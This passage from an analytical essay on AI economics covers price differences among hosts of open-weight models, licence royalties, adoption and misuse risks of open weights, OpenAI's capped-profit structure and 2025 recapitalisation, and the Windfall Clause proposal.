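Prices for the same open model have not converged across hosts. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared hosts running the same models on the same tasks and found that prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8. Hosts that charged more tended to be faster (the correlation between price and delay was −0.61), but they were no more accurate, even though accuracy varied by tens of percentage points on harder tasks. Identical weights can give different answers if a host compresses the model to save memory or sets it up badly. Customers seem to pay extra for speed but not for accuracy, probably because few of them measure accuracy.

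Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks like a different kind of exception. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* found that Moonshot and several independent hosts all charge about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It calls this odd because the hosts' costs differ, but it found no evidence that Moonshot sets their prices. The hosts may be charging close to cost, since the combined price of $18 for a million of each is almost the same as the $17.70 that Zhou calculated for running K3 on a rented server. A large host probably processes more tokens per machine than that calculation assumed, so the price may also include some profit.

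K3's licence also lets Moonshot recover some of the revenue it gave up by publishing the weights. A company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement if its total revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Moonshot has been asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, although the talks were still at an early stage in late August. A host that hands over 30% of its revenue must charge $1.43 for every dollar of cost to break even. Customers would probably pay most of the extra 43 cents, so the royalty would undo some of the price competition that publishing the weights created.

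DeepSeek charges no royalty and depends on lower costs than other hosts. On the day it announced its August price increase, it published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence. The increase weakens Liang's claim that other hosts can't profit from DeepSeek's models. The hypothetical host in the previous section, with costs four times DeepSeek's, needed 40 months to recover the price of a server. It would need about nine months at the new peak price and about 18 at the off-peak price. Unless the real cost gap is much wider, DeepSeek will struggle to keep those prices without losing customers to other hosts.

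Open models also push down the prices of closed ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which the customers who value AI least take the cheap open version, those who value it most stay with the premium closed one, and the closed developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. Open weights therefore also benefit many people who never use an open model.

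### The companies' reasons

Liang gives a moral reason and a commercial one for openness. In the unconfirmed transcript on 虎嗅网, he says that DeepSeek's vision requires openness and that the company could not keep its staff together without that vision. By contrast, he says, Zhipu's openness seems forced. Reuters reports that he expects to keep even DeepSeek's most advanced models open.

The commercial reason for openness is the size of the market. Liang says that a traditional software company with a few billion dollars a year in sales might keep only tens or hundreds of millions if it gave its product away, whereas AI might eventually account for 10% of GDP, so a small part of it would be plenty. This shows that DeepSeek could afford to be open, but not that openness improves its chances. For that, he relies on the claim that any company trying to keep most of the gains will meet so much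 resistance that it fails. His main evidence is that DeepSeek succeeded with little money and, by his account, ordinary people, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also succeeded with closed models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more conventional business case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta makes its money mainly from advertising. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing its Llama models did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's closed technology, as Meta's apps rely on Apple's phones. Businesses often gain when something used alongside their product gets cheaper, as carmakers do when petrol prices fall.

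That case is weaker now because Meta sells access to its models through an API. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes Meta's latest release as a partial return to openness. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the new licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers can use the model for free, and seven other companies offered it through their own platforms at launch. Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, to itself, citing security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

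The French developer Mistral uses openness as a selling point. It published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 and advertises the model as a basis for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government or company can own, modify and run on its own machines. A bank or defence ministry that won't send its data abroad may consider only models it can download.

Amazon (2026) also cites customers' desire for control as its reason for publishing the weights of Ergo, a model for coding and office work, on 1 December. It has many other products and services to sell those customers, including hosting for Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's hosting service charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A faster version, still in limited preview, runs on a chip that Amazon designed and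 produces up to 2,200 tokens a second. Ergo's licence has the same $20 million threshold for hosts as Kimi K3's, so Google and Microsoft can't resell Ergo without Amazon's agreement.

Openness is the purpose of the work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. Ai2 publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights, so that other researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does. When a company releases only the weights, others can use the model but can't reproduce it.

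### Would they have earned more by keeping the weights?

Publishing weights counts as profit restraint only if the developer expected to earn more by keeping them private. For example, a developer might expect to sell 100 trillion tokens of a closed model at a profit of $1 per million, or $100 million in all. If it published the weights, total use might quadruple to 400 trillion tokens, but other hosts would serve 60% of them and competition would halve the profit per token. The developer would then sell 160 trillion tokens at a profit of 50 cents per million and earn $80 million. Publishing would cost it $20 million, unless it could make that up by selling something else.

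Releasing Ergo's weights is probably not restraint, because Amazon has many other products to sell and Ergo's licence keeps Amazon's largest competitors from hosting the model freely. Mistral's open releases probably aren't restraint either, because they attract customers who might otherwise not buy from Mistral at all. By Zuckerberg's account, Meta gave up little by publishing Llama. Meta may now be giving up some API revenue by releasing Muse Spark Open, but that is its second-best model and the licence limits commercial use.

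DeepSeek is the best candidate for profit restraint among the companies. It lets other hosts run its strongest models for free, even though API customers are its main source of income. If it kept the weights, it could raise prices without other hosts undercutting it with the same model. But it would still have to compete with Zhipu and Moonshot, and a closed DeepSeek would probably have become much less famous. If its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is right that openness helps the business in the long run, releasing the weights is restraint only over a year or two.

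Ai2 forgoes sales, but it has no shareholders to receive the profit. Its choice is closer to a university's decision to publish its research.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure the trade-off across the industry using data from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. They built a two-stage model in which owners decide how open to be and application developers then choose which model to build on. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that owners must be open mainly for the long-term benefits. This supports the view that openness is costly at first, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because an economic model of this kind generally assumes that owners do what is most profitable. A developer that opened its models out of conviction would probably look the same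 as one with a long-term plan.

### Savings and adoption

Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech estimated in 2025 how much customers could save by using open models more often. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their study, closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Nagle and Yue then identified cases where customers used a closed model even though a better and cheaper open one was available. Switching to the open model in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

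That estimate of what customers could have saved assumes that buyers should care about little besides measured performance and price. Amazon's figures for Ergo suggest why buyers might reasonably disagree. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo costs $1.41 per task and completes 65.4% of tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs about ten times as much and completes 85.3%. Ergo is much cheaper per completed task, but it fails on about 20 more tasks per hundred. If each failure costs the customer more than about $64 in staff time, which an engineer could easily spend finding and fixing one bad piece of code, Opus is the better buy.

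Open models have gained ground since then. Tunguz found in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that they accounted for 69.1% of OpenRouter tokens for which the type of model was known. Their share of spending is probably far smaller. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 69% of tokens would account for about 18% of spending. The shift may also be slower among customers who switch models less readily than OpenRouter's do.

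The best evidence on individual companies comes from a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. They collected documents from, and held briefings with, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and competitive in quality. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the details. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid any money to a Chinese developer.

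A committee that wants fewer Chinese models in use chose these three companies, so they can't show how common this kind of use is. They do show why revenue is a poor measure of how much people use open models. Alibaba also didn't necessarily give up profit on all of this use. Airbnb might well have refused to send guests' messages to an API in China, in which case Alibaba lost little by letting it run Qwen for free.

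DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months. The committees see a deliberate Chinese strategy here of offering models cheaply, making foreign customers dependent and then starting to charge. But a company that already has the weights can keep running them on the terms it accepted, so a developer can charge it more only for something new.

Some of the savings may depend on closed developers' spending. The committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities. Training one model on another's outputs is known as distillation. If those findings are right, open models depend partly on work that closed developers paid for, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Open models might then improve more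 slowly if they took too much revenue from closed developers.

### How far behind open models are

How much a developer gives up by publishing a model depends on how good the alternatives are. If customers can already download something similar, the developer gives up little. The table shows the best open and closed scores on six of the tests that Amazon published with Ergo. Some scores come from Amazon's own runs and others from public leaderboards.

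| Test | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Opus 5.5, 90.8 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Ergo, 31.5 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
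| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 |

Open models have caught up with closed ones on some of these tests but score less than half as high on others. The gap is widest on very long tasks. The near-tie on professional work may be weak evidence of equal ability, because almost every model in Amazon's comparison, including the previous generation, scores above 80 on that test.

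Scores also depend on who runs the test. Mistral's announcement reports a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for Large 4, just ahead of 40% for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Amazon reverses their order, reporting 30.1% for Large 4 and 36.9% for GLM-5.3. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the closed models' most impressive improvements. That would help explain why customers still pay so much more for closed models.

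A closed developer can therefore charge high prices for long, difficult work, where no open model is a good substitute, while open models hold down the price of routine work. Interconnects predicts that the businesses built around open models will earn more in total than the closed developers, but that the money will be spread across many firms. If so, open weights could help the economy a lot but bring little benefit to the developers that publish them.

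### How long openness lasts

Software companies have often become less open as they grew. The database company MongoDB adopted a stricter licence in 2018, after cloud companies began selling hosted versions of open-source products without sharing the revenue. The search company Elastic did the same in 2021, followed by HashiCorp, which makes cloud management tools, in 2023 and Redis, another database company, in 2024. All four had attracted users with generous terms, then tightened them once larger companies were making money from their work.

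The old versions stayed open, so other people could build on them. Amazon led OpenSearch, a continuation of Elastic's software. Developers continued HashiCorp's Terraform as OpenTofu and Redis as Valkey. Elastic brought back an open-source licence as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same in 2025. The threat of losing users to a free copy seems to have limited how much these companies could restrict their software.

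AI developers face less of that threat. Volunteers can maintain a database for years, but keeping an old model competitive means training a new one, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that wants to become less open can leave its old weights public and restrict the next model. Within a year or so, few customers will want the old one. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 but kept GPT-3's private the following year.

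Chinese developers have recently both tightened and loosened their licences. 虎嗅网's licence survey found that Alibaba asks hosts of Qwen3.8-Max for a separate agreement if they and their affiliates earn more than $50 million a year. The same rule covers companies that use the model in coding and office assistants, which would compete with Alibaba's own products. Alibaba still publishes a smaller Qwen model under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence similar to the MIT licence. In April 2026, MiniMax banned commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, but the licence for M3, released two months later, allows commercial use in products earning up to $20 million a year. Zhipu allowed only non-commercial research on its first ChatGLM model but has since moved to the MIT licence.

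Competition may explain MiniMax's retreat as well as Zhipu's generosity. A strict licence burdens users, who can avoid it while a similar model is available under MIT terms. If competition is the explanation, openness will last as long as several developers have similarly capable models, and will weaken if one of them pulls ahead. DeepSeek has not yet tightened its licence, but it has also never had a long lead over other open developers.

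### Copies nobody can recall

A company that sells access through an API can block a dangerous user or fix a flaw for every customer at once, but it can't do either with a downloaded copy. The House committees say that an AI model can be renamed and built into other products without any sign of its origin, and that anyone can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in its cybersecurity tests, but that figure is for the model as released and may not hold once someone modifies it.

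The danger grows as open models improve. According to the committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Such cases don't show how much the open model added, since the attacker might have succeeded with other software. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours Liang spent with investors.

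Defenders of open weights reply that keeping weights secret is also dangerous. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models with open-source software, which outsiders can study, modify and improve, and which now supports most of the internet. Researchers with the weights can look for hidden behaviour that a developer missed or did not disclose. Publishing the weights also spreads control, since no single company can cut customers off, change the model without telling them or decide alone who may use it.

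The comparison with software is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers can publish a fix and most users have good reason to install it, but an attacker who uses a model to break into computer systems has no reason to install a safer version. Weights also reveal less than source code, because nobody can yet reliably tell how a model will behave by reading its parameters. The argument about control is stronger, particularly for customers who would otherwise depend on two or three companies.

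Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so a developer that is unsure can wait and release them later. Customers and researchers go without the model in the meantime, and waiting prevents little harm if another developer has already released a similarly capable one. The decision therefore matters most for the developer about to release the most capable open model so far, which is also the one that could earn the most by keeping its model closed.

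## Caps on investors' returns and promises to share windfalls

A developer that keeps its best model closed can still promise to share what the model earns. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in March 2019, when it had about 100 staff and focused on research rather than products. It had raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI now expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and didn't think it could raise that much in donations.

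### OpenAI's 2019 structure

OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership, controlled by its nonprofit, that capped returns for both investors and employees. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* gives the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower because later investors would be taking less risk.

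Other rules limited investors' influence. Everyone with a stake agreed in writing that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first.

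In 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the worry behind the cap. He said a company that built AGI might capture a vast share of all future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

The caps fell for later investors. Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence. The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

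If those increases compounded, a cap of 100 would reach about 207 after four years and 619 after ten. Few companies grow by 20% a year for long, so an investor who had reached the cap but had not yet been paid could fall back below it just by waiting. If the reports are right, OpenAI had greatly weakened its cap well before removing it.

### When a cap starts to matter

Until returns reach the cap, a capped investor gains as much from each extra dollar of profit as an uncapped one. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which is equivalent to 58% a year for ten years or 26% a year for twenty. OpenAI could therefore have done very well without the cap affecting those investors.

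The cap did reduce what a stake was worth before the outcome was known, because it limited the payout from the best outcomes. Suppose an investor sees a 2% chance of a thousandfold return, an 18% chance of a tenfold return and an 80% chance of losing everything. Without a cap, the average return is 21.8 times the investment. A cap of 100 times reduces that to 3.8 times, and a cap of eight times reduces it to 1.6 times. Over ten years, a return of 1.6 times is less than 5% a year, which is low for such a risky investment.

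A cap can also make investors more cautious, but only once their returns are close to it. Suppose a stake is worth 90 times the original investment, and the company is considering a plan that is equally likely to triple the stake's value or destroy it. An uncapped investor would have 135 times the original investment on average, and might favour the plan. With a cap of 100 times, the average falls to 50, so the investor should oppose it. If the stake were worth only twice the original investment, both investors would gain on average from the same gamble.

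The nonprofit's financial interest was partly the opposite, because it had a capped stake of its own but was also entitled to everything above investors' ceilings. A gamble that might push returns far above those ceilings could therefore look attractive to the nonprofit even if it was likely to fail. The nonprofit's directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of that interest.

### A cap compared with a 26% stake

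In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock and gave the nonprofit 26% of it. Whether that was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much the company eventually pays its owners (V) and on the total that capped investors and employees could have received (C):

nonprofit's share under the cap = V − C, or nothing if V is below C

nonprofit's share with a 26% stake = 0.26 × V

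The two amounts are equal when V = C / 0.74. If the capped claims total $300 billion, the stake gives the nonprofit more than the old arrangement would have only if the company pays out less than about $405 billion. The first formula leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake, so it may understate what the old arrangement would have paid when V is small.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
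|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $300 billion figure is illustrative, because OpenAI never published the total. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine put it at about $272 billion in 2024, and each later funding round would have added to it. If the reported 20% annual increases applied to every investor, $300 billion would have grown to about $1.86 trillion after ten years, and the break-even point to about $2.5 trillion.

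Uncertainty makes the old claim more valuable. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of paying out $100 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $4.1 trillion, the average payout would be $500 billion. The stake would still be worth $130 billion on average, but the old claim to everything above a $300 billion cap would be worth $380 billion, all of it from the chance of the larger payout. Even if the capped claims had grown to $1.86 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth $224 billion.

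These comparisons assume that the company is worth the same under either structure. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, written about an earlier plan, explains how a new structure could raise its value. If a company is worth $30 billion under awkward governance and would be worth $100 billion under a normal structure, a nonprofit that trades the whole company for 40% of the new one gains $10 billion. Removing the cap could benefit the nonprofit in the same way, but only if it made the company much more valuable. In the risky example with a $300 billion cap, OpenAI's average payout would have to nearly triple, to about $1.46 trillion, for a 26% stake to be worth as much as the old claim.

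### The new terms and OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI valued the 26% stake held by its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, at about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" without giving the formula. In the $5 trillion row of the table, the warrant would have to deliver another 68% of the company to match the old claim.

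The deal also changed who would benefit from AGI. Microsoft's contract had excluded AGI, and Altman told Congress in 2023 that the technology was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Fortune reported that under the new terms Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that an expert panel judges to be AGI. If AGI is as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, this change in access could matter as much as the cap.

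In his May 2025 letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The company's lawyers gave a more practical reason in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it didn't offer traditional equity. In Fortune (2025), Altman added that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies.

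Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that if competition had made enormous profits unlikely, as Altman argued, the caps would have become irrelevant and investors would have had little reason to object to them. That is mostly right, although investors with low caps could reach them without any company dominating AGI. Someone who bought in when OpenAI was worth $150 billion, with returns capped at six times their investment, would reach the cap when the company was worth about $900 billion, ignoring later share issues. The lawyers' argument explains why OpenAI wanted to remove the cap, whereas Altman's explains why the public might need it less.

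OpenAI might have been able to raise new money without lifting the caps on old investments. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped stock but sees no reason to give it to earlier ones. OpenAI had reportedly let investors in two rounds reclaim $26.6 billion if it missed deadlines for restructuring. But, as thezvi notes, people who had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion were unlikely to want their money back once it was worth $500 billion. However, OpenAI did need Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and Microsoft had little reason to accept a cap on its stake while new investors had none.

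### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the deal. In return, they asked mostly for terms on how the company is controlled. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of stock, Class N. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release. California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own rights.

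The conditions deal much less with money. California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes no valuation of the financial claim the nonprofit gave up.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called this control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. At the closing, every Foundation director except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, though one more was due to leave that board within a year.

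### How much the nonprofit gave up

The deal moved more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, from the nonprofit to investors, by thezvi's estimate. The nonprofit's loss, using Levine's figure for the caps, would be $98 billion if OpenAI paid its owners $500 billion in total, and $468 billion if it paid them $1 trillion. The loss would pass $250 billion when total payouts reached about $705 billion. The estimate therefore depends on OpenAI being worth far more than its valuation at the time, or on its having a reasonable chance of extreme success, which many of its investors presumably believed it had.

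OpenAI's lawyers denied that any charitable assets had been diverted. They said the nonprofit had received a capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets priced by an independent valuer, and had also kept its claim to returns above the caps. It would now swap both the stake and the claim for stock. The lawyers wrote this five months before the final terms, so their account isn't evidence that the nonprofit's 26% stake was enough.

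A better defence is that the Foundation can use its money sooner. Under the cap it might have waited decades for most of it, but now it can sell stock as soon as it finds a buyer. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, describes this in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) as a direct path to resources before AGI arrives. He also announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and society's resilience to AI. For a nonprofit that expects AGI soon and wants to prepare for it, a dollar now could easily be as useful as several received later.

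The Foundation may spend some of that money with OpenAI itself. Obsolete predicted that the Foundation would largely buy OpenAI's services for other nonprofits and governments. That could help the recipients, but part of the money would go to OpenAI's other shareholders as profit.

The nonprofit probably gave up claims worth more than it received, based on the public evidence. The size of the loss is very uncertain because OpenAI has not published the total of the caps or the warrant's formula.

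### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and put in $38 million in its early years, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that a nine-person jury in Oakland found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

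The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or enriched its leaders unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't settle whether the exchange was fair, but it does show that a promise to humanity can be weak when a donor has only three years to sue over it.

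OpenAI has since limited what it pays Microsoft in another way. Microsoft owns stock in OpenAI and also receives a share of its revenue, which an April 2026 agreement reportedly capped at $38 billion in total. This could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion by 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Unlike the 2019 cap, which left more for the public, this one leaves more for shareholders. If the whole saving eventually reached them, the Foundation would receive about $25 billion through its 26% stake.

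Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June without settling on a date. A month after the filing, Bracy (2026) and her co-author Orson Aguilar urged American regulators in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* to make the company disclose its governance risks before it lists. The two, who represent a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring plan, say California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

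They also point out that the Class N stock is separate from the 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell its entire financial interest and still choose the board. Selling would give it money to spend and remove its own reason to favour profit, but the public would then benefit from OpenAI's later growth only through taxes and whatever the Foundation had bought with the proceeds. A public listing would also make it much harder to bring back a cap, since thousands of new shareholders would have paid for shares with unlimited returns.

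### Would a cap make a company more trustworthy?

The main economic argument for limiting payouts is about protecting buyers rather than sharing wealth. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits provide so much of certain services because buyers sometimes can't judge what they are getting. Someone who pays an aid organisation to feed people abroad, for example, can't easily check that the food arrived. The owners of an ordinary business could deliver less and keep the difference, but people who run a nonprofit aren't allowed to pay its surplus to themselves, so they have less reason to cheat. Hansmann recognised that this ban also makes it harder for nonprofits to raise capital.

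The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). A seller agrees a price and then chooses a level of quality that the customer can't enforce in court. Cutting quality saves money, but the seller dislikes letting customers down. The owner of a business can take the saving in cash. The head of a nonprofit can take it only as perks, such as a nicer office or a lighter workload, which are worth less to them than cash. In simplified form, the seller cuts quality if

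d × money saved > personal cost of letting customers down

where d is the value to the seller of each dollar saved. For an owner d is 1, while for the head of a nonprofit it is lower. Suppose a cut saves $100 and the seller would pay $60 to avoid the guilt. The owner makes the cut, but the head of a nonprofit with a d of 0.5 doesn't. Customers who understand this will pay the nonprofit more, so even a fairly selfish founder may choose to start one.

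Under a hundredfold cap, investors' d stays at 1 until they reach the cap, then falls to zero. OpenAI's first investors therefore had almost the same reason to want quality cut as investors in any other start-up. Later investors with single-digit caps would have reached them sooner, but only after a return that would delight most investors.

A much lower cap would put investors off while the business was risky. To attract them, it must be at least

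lowest acceptable cap = required return / chance of success

An investor who wants 10% a year for ten years needs to get back 2.6 times their money on average. If the company has a one-in-three chance of success and is otherwise worthless, the cap must be at least 7.8 times the investment. A cap of 100 times suits an investor who puts the chance of success at about one in forty, an estimate that may have been reasonable for an AI laboratory without products in 2019. Investors will accept a cap low enough to change everyday decisions only when most of the risk has gone, and by then earlier investors hold claims with higher caps.

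Investors don't usually decide how carefully a company tests a model. OpenAI's limits on directors' stakes were closer to what Hansmann had in mind, because directors without shares couldn't profit from cutting corners. The hardest test of those limits came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him, and he returned within days. Critics attributed the employees' support to their financial stakes, a claim OpenAI's lawyers called outrageous and without evidence. Whatever the motive, independent directors had little power once the staff could threaten to leave.

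The theories also fit only part of what an AI company sells. Customers can test whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily check how a developer handles their data or whether it skipped safety tests. In those areas, a credible limit on profit could increase trust. But if a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims won't be the developer's customers, so a developer could keep its customers' trust and still impose too much risk on everyone else.

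### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's cap depended on how much each investor had put in. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that companies promise to share a portion of their profits that depends on how large those profits are relative to the world economy. The promise would apply only to profits so large that a company would need a fundamental breakthrough in AI to earn them. The company would share a higher percentage of each successive band of profits, as in a progressive income tax.

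| Annual profit as a share of world output | Donated from profit in that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of the profit.

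Under the schedule, companies that are merely very large owe surprisingly little. If world output were $120 trillion, a company earning $200 billion a year would owe $800 million. Even the $488 billion payment is far less than the $1.3 trillion a 26% shareholder would receive if the company paid out all its profit that year. The clause yields more than a 26% stake only when one company's profits exceed about 13% of world output. OpenAI's old cap was much stricter at that scale. A company paying out $5 trillion a year would satisfy $300 billion of capped claims in about 22 days, and everything after that would go to the nonprofit.

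O'Keefe and colleagues set the rates low so that signatories would always gain from earning more and could still compete with companies that hadn't signed. They also wanted small payments to begin before a true windfall, so that everyone could see whether the arrangement worked.

The legal argument for windfall promises depends on companies signing early. American courts usually defer to directors on donations, and judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. In 2005, when Facebook was a small company, it gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that sum outright in 2005 would have been absurd, but the options were reasonable because such success was unlikely. A windfall promise could be reasonable for the same reason.

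To show how little such a promise would cost, the paper supposes that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. Discounting at 10% a year, it puts the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. That figure looks too low, since the same assumptions give roughly $1 billion, but the cost is still modest for a large company.

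The expected cost rises quickly as a windfall becomes more likely. If a company today saw a 10% chance of owing the same payments starting in ten years, the expected cost would be around $190 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to defend a gift of that size, and shareholders would have good reason to sue. The leading developers may already have missed the best time to sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that companies might evade the clause through loopholes or creative accounting. A company could move profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or keep reinvesting so that it never reported a windfall. Careful drafting might prevent some of this, but they admit the clause alone probably can't stop a company from intentionally breaking its promise. A company earning 2% of world output could also afford to fight almost anyone in court.

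Another danger, as OpenAI's experience suggests, is that the parties may lawfully agree to change the promise. The nonprofit was the only body entitled to profits above the cap, and its board approved the exchange unanimously. A windfall clause would be harder to undo if many independent beneficiaries could each enforce it, but companies would probably be more reluctant to sign such a clause for that reason.

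Some people would rather have governments tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could reduce what a company owes under it if the combined burden of the tax and the clause became too heavy. They favor a private promise because it needs the consent of one company instead of a political majority, and because its money can cross borders. A tax in the United States would do little for a worker in Kenya who lost their job because of an American model.

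### Pledges and public funds

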